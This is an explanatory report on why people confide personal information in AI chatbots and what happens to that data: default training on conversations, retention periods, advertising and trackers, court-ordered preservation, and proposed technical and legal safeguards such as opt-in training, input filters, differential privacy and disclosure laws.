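The software found identifying details in over 70% of the conversations, but much of what it detected was not confiding. Many of the names belonged to other people or to characters in stories. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, and the software often missed these. Intimate material also came up during ordinary tasks. For example, requests for help writing messages often involved personal relationships.

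Users may have chosen WildChat to keep their activity away from OpenAI, which would make sexual and forbidden requests more common there than elsewhere. Mireshghallah and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from the logs whether people thought they were addressing the chatbot, the company behind it or the researchers who collected the data. Without knowing that, we can't tell how much of the disclosure was oversharing.

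### Understood but not judged

These explanations are compatible with one another and with the original concern. People may open up to an assistant because it seems to understand them as a person would but doesn't seem to judge them. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Humanlikeness alone can't explain this, because the people they kept it from are human. A lack of judgement alone doesn't fully explain it either, since a paper diary is also free of judgement but can't reply. Cox quotes a participant in the memory experiment who had talked to the forgetful chatbot, had not felt judged, and compared it to "journaling with helpful prompts".

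In a 2021 study, Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed users of Replika, a companion chatbot, and found a similar mixture. According to Croes and colleagues' summary of the study, people who see the chatbot as both non-judgemental and caring feel secure, which makes them comfortable sharing more deeply. Gabriel and colleagues rely on Skjuve's study in their 2024 report.

Such interviews are good evidence of how confiding feels to people who do it. They can't show that Replika's humanlike features caused the disclosure, because they don't compare Replika with a plainer chatbot, and people who disliked Replika had probably stopped using it. They also can't show how common the experience is among users of general assistants. People go to Replika for company, whereas the most common request in the main WildChat sample was for an explanation of something. Replika users may be more like the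 six people interviewed by Zhang and colleagues who treated the assistant as a friend or therapist than like the other thirteen.

The combined explanation could account for some of the disagreement among experiments on style and appearance, if friendly wording makes a chatbot seem understanding while a humanlike face makes people feel watched. But it can fit almost any result, because researchers can always attribute a rise in disclosure to understanding and a fall to fear of judgement. A proper test would separately vary how understanding the chatbot seems and whether people believe a human is observing, whereas Gratch and colleagues varied only whether people believed this.

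One woman whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed never gave ChatGPT her phone number or address because she did not want human reviewers to be able to track her. The participants who believed that a colleague was watching from another room were also guarded because they had a human observer in mind. Users who never think about reviewers lack that reason to hold back. Removing an assistant's name and warm manner would not give them one, and might even strengthen their impression that nobody is there.

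## What happens to the data, and the safeguards proposed

The fourth step of the argument, that users lose control of the data they disclose, is easier to check than the others because companies publish policies on what they do with conversations. In late 2026, the companies behind leading assistants generally train on users' conversations unless the user opts out, and some use them to choose advertisements. The step therefore largely holds for people who never change their settings, and people who do change them regain only some control.

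### Training and storage

King and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and related documents from six companies that, by some estimates, hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six train on consumers' conversations by default, although for Amazon they had to rely on a notice in the chatbot itself. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the conversations of people who had opted in. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as training on users' inputs by default too.

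AI companies usually don't train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises not to do so unless the customer opts in, whereas individuals have to opt out. Opting out covers only new conversations and, as Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) points out, doesn't erase what the user has already shared.

The table compares five assistants. The retention rule for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the other retention rules come from the policies that King and colleagues read in 2025. The advertising column follows Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026), which describes advertising in the assistants as of 6 December 2026.

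| Assistant | Trains on consumers' chats by default | How long the company keeps chats | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Ads in the chat |
| Claude | Yes, with an opt-out | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training | None |
| Gemini | Yes, with an opt-out | 18 months by default; three years if a human reviews them | None in the app |
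| Meta AI | Yes; users in the EU can object | No clear limit | Chats help target ads on Facebook and Instagram |
| Copilot | Yes, with an opt-out | Deletes them periodically | Ads in the chat |

These periods have exceptions. King and colleagues found that every developer appears to keep some conversations indefinitely, mainly to investigate safety problems or check quality. People may also read users' conversations, as the interviewee who withheld her phone number from ChatGPT feared. Google and OpenAI mention human reviewers in their policies, and contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information.

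Users can also reveal more in a conversation than they set out to share. King and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with HIV and mentions having caught it by injecting drugs. Microsoft promises to remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training, but a story like this could still identify someone without them.

Users can change many of these settings, but most leave the defaults alone, especially when a setting doesn't visibly affect the product. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as an attempt to make people feel guilty about opting out.

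### Advertising and trackers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026, on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses ads partly by what the user is discussing. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's saved memories. A user who turns personalisation off still gets ads based on the current conversation. Users can avoid ads altogether by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer messages and features on the free one.

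OpenAI does not give users' conversations to advertisers or place ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics. However, its help page lists no similar limit on whether past chats about those topics can influence ads shown beside other conversations.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises tests by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers can also target ads by uploading lists of contact details for OpenAI to match with its users. OpenAI responded that advertisers can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, and that they can't see who matched.

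Meta uses conversations to target ads outside the chat. Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) dates the practice to 16 December 2025. Proton sells a competing private assistant, but Zoltan gives the same account of what Meta does. Under contextual integrity, such reuse can violate a user's privacy even if no advertiser reads the conversation, because the user gave the information to get an answer.

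Parts of some conversations reach other companies. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined the web and mobile versions of nine AI services in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. Several sent chat titles, users' prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with an identifier that could link them to a particular person. A title alone may expose a secret, since assistants usually write titles that summarise the conversation. Some services also put conversations at public web addresses without access controls, which let trackers read them in full. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that, in the same study, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after the user rejected cookies.

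### Courts and governments

A court can make a company keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and on 13 May 2025 federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI complied from mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended that September. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although the users who had written to ChatGPT were not parties to the case. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

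Governments can obtain conversations too. In its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2025) promises to disclose users' data only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The law often lets doctors and lawyers refuse to reveal what a patient or client has told them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a similar privilege for conversations with AI.

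### Making the assistant less humanlike

Removing the cues that make an assistant seem like a trustworthy social partner is one way to prevent the first two steps. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers ask whether a humanlike feature's benefits justify the likelihood and severity of harm before adding it. They leave open whether harms should count for more than benefits, and whether to rule out any feature that could do especially severe harm. They also acknowledge that developers have a motive to add humanlike features, which can keep users engaged and emotionally reliant.

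Some cues arise unintentionally in training, so Gabriel and colleagues also recommend experiments in a closed test environment. In their example, a developer discovers that an assistant's friendliness leads users to overshare. The researchers suggest protecting the data with privacy-enhancing technologies, which acts on the fourth step and leaves the friendliness in place.

That choice is sensible because the experiments disagree about which cues increase disclosure. A test before release would have to compare whole versions of an assistant, because cues may interact. To detect oversharing, it would also have to tell participants who would receive their information and then ask what they wish they had left out.

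Gabriel and colleagues favour measuring users' behaviour as well as asking them about it, because users may not notice how an assistant affects them. They also recommend following users over time and finding out who is most susceptible, a group likely to include lonely people and children. These studies also put privacy at risk, because researchers have to collect intimate conversations to run them.

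Removing warmth after release can hurt people. When the developers of the companion app Replika added safety mechanisms, affectionate companions became cold and dismissive. Users described themselves as "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one. Gabriel and colleagues suggest explaining such changes and involving users in making them. The episode is a strong reason to test early, as is the fact that making a companion colder does not retrieve the information users have already shared.

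### Telling users that it is an AI

Gabriel and colleagues report a near-consensus that AI systems should disclose that they are AI. They argue that concealing this is wrong in itself, because people cannot freely decide how to deal with a partner without knowing what it is. This is a good argument for labeling AI systems, even if labels don't change how much personal information users share.

Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that labels prevent some of the harms of anthropomorphism, but their evidence concerns persuasion. They cite a 2023 study by Elise Karinshak and colleagues that, judging by its title, tested a language model's ability to write pro-vaccination messages. People were less willing to endorse health messages labeled as AI-generated, but people who discount a machine's advice may still feel comfortable telling it secrets.

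The experiments that presented a partner as either human or machine give little reason to expect that labeling an assistant as a machine would reduce disclosure. The label could even reassure people who follow the machine heuristic. Most users of ChatGPT or Claude already know they are talking to a machine. They are more likely to overlook that the company will store the conversation and may train on it, so a notice about this would be more useful.

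### Help at the moment of typing

Warnings and filters act on the third step, between trust and disclosure. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information, but a warning in a privacy notice is easy to miss. King and colleagues think users may be more likely to notice information linked from the chat itself. Most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were unconcerned even after hearing a direct explanation of the risks.

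Gabriel and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people stop and think. For example, they cite a short delay before an AI's advice appears, which can reduce overreliance on it. A pause before sending a sensitive message might work similarly, but the evidence for that is only indirect because it comes from a study of how people take advice.

Rescriber, a browser extension, detects personal details in a message to a chatbot and lets the user delete them or replace them with something vaguer before sending. Its developers tested it with 12 people and found that it helped them reduce unnecessary disclosure. The participants rated a version running on a small language model about as highly as one using OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is encouraging because a small model can run on the user's own computer, whereas a filter on a company's server can only find the details after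 they have been sent to that company. But a 12-person study of a privacy tool can't show how many users would keep it switched on for months.

Filters work best on details that the task doesn't need, such as the names in an email that a user wants translated. They are less useful when the sensitive part is the point of the conversation. A filter could remove the employer's name from the message from the man who drinks every evening, but it would have to leave in the drinking and the shaking hands for him to get useful advice. If he is logged in, the company can still link the message to his account. Removing his name protects him mainly from human reviewers and from anyone who later sees the text without the account details.

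Users can take some precautions without extra software. Jennifer King, who led the study of privacy policies, suggested several in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), including redacting sensitive files before uploading them, opting out of training and using temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ*, the company does not train on these chats, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

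### Limiting what the company can do

The remaining safeguards are meant to make confiding in assistants less harmful, on the assumption that people will keep doing it. They would help whether users confide out of affection, for convenience, or because they believe a machine won't repeat what they say.

The simplest safeguard is to store conversations for less time. Google once kept searches linked to people's accounts indefinitely, but in 2020 it changed the default to 18 months, which suggests that a large company can operate without old data. But investigators of abuse would have fewer records, and an assistant could no longer draw on old conversations. Deleting a conversation also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

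King and colleagues recommend that companies train only on the conversations of people who opt in. Anthropic's earlier policy shows that a leading developer can do this, but its reversal suggests that demand for data makes the practice hard to sustain voluntarily. An opt-in rule for training would not cover storage, advertising or disclosure under court orders.

Some technologies would keep the conversation from the company altogether. Gabriel and colleagues call this aim input privacy, meaning that someone else's computer can process a person's information without the computer's owner getting a copy to reuse. One method is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with scrambled data and return a scrambled answer that only the user can read. Another is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that hides data even from the server's owner. Homomorphic encryption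 is very slow for large language models, while enclaves require users to trust the hardware and the software running on it. Both methods would make it harder for a company to spot dangerous uses.

People can avoid sending their conversations to a company by running a model on their own computer. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as developers whose frontier models were available for private hosting. Such an assistant could be as charming as any other, but what users told it would stay on their computer. However, the largest models need expensive hardware, and smaller ones are less capable.

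Differential privacy addresses a narrower problem, that a trained model may repeat something from its training data. The developer adds random noise during training so that the result depends very little on any one person's data. In the standard definition, adding or removing that person's data can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. This factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn.

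If a company trained a model with a small ε on the drinking man's conversation, the model would be almost as unlikely to reveal his secret as if he had never used the assistant. This guarantee covers the model's output, but the company would normally still have the original conversation, which an employee could read, a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

### What the law requires

Some of the newest laws on humanlike AI focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, regular reminders for users the operator knows to be minors, and a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. The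 notice requirements in both laws don't limit how long a company keeps what users disclose or whether it trains AI on it.

General privacy laws govern the data. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to see and delete information a company holds about them, and to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health details. It doesn't prohibit companies from collecting this information, and King and colleagues expect it to be hard to apply to what a company infers by combining many chats. The United States has no comparable federal law, and they recommend introducing one.

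The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows a company to process data it needs for its business if this doesn't override people's rights. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's European policy requires consent for personalised ads, which can draw on past chats, but relies on legitimate interest for generic ads. OpenAI still uses the content of the current chat to select generic ads.

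In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to an AI, let them delete their chat history, and get their separate consent to train on the conversations. Of these laws and proposals, the Chinese draft fits the concern about oversharing most closely, because it limits how data can be used by the services users are most likely to confide in. Its protection would still depend on how companies ask for consent, since a user who trusts a companion may readily agree if the companion asks.
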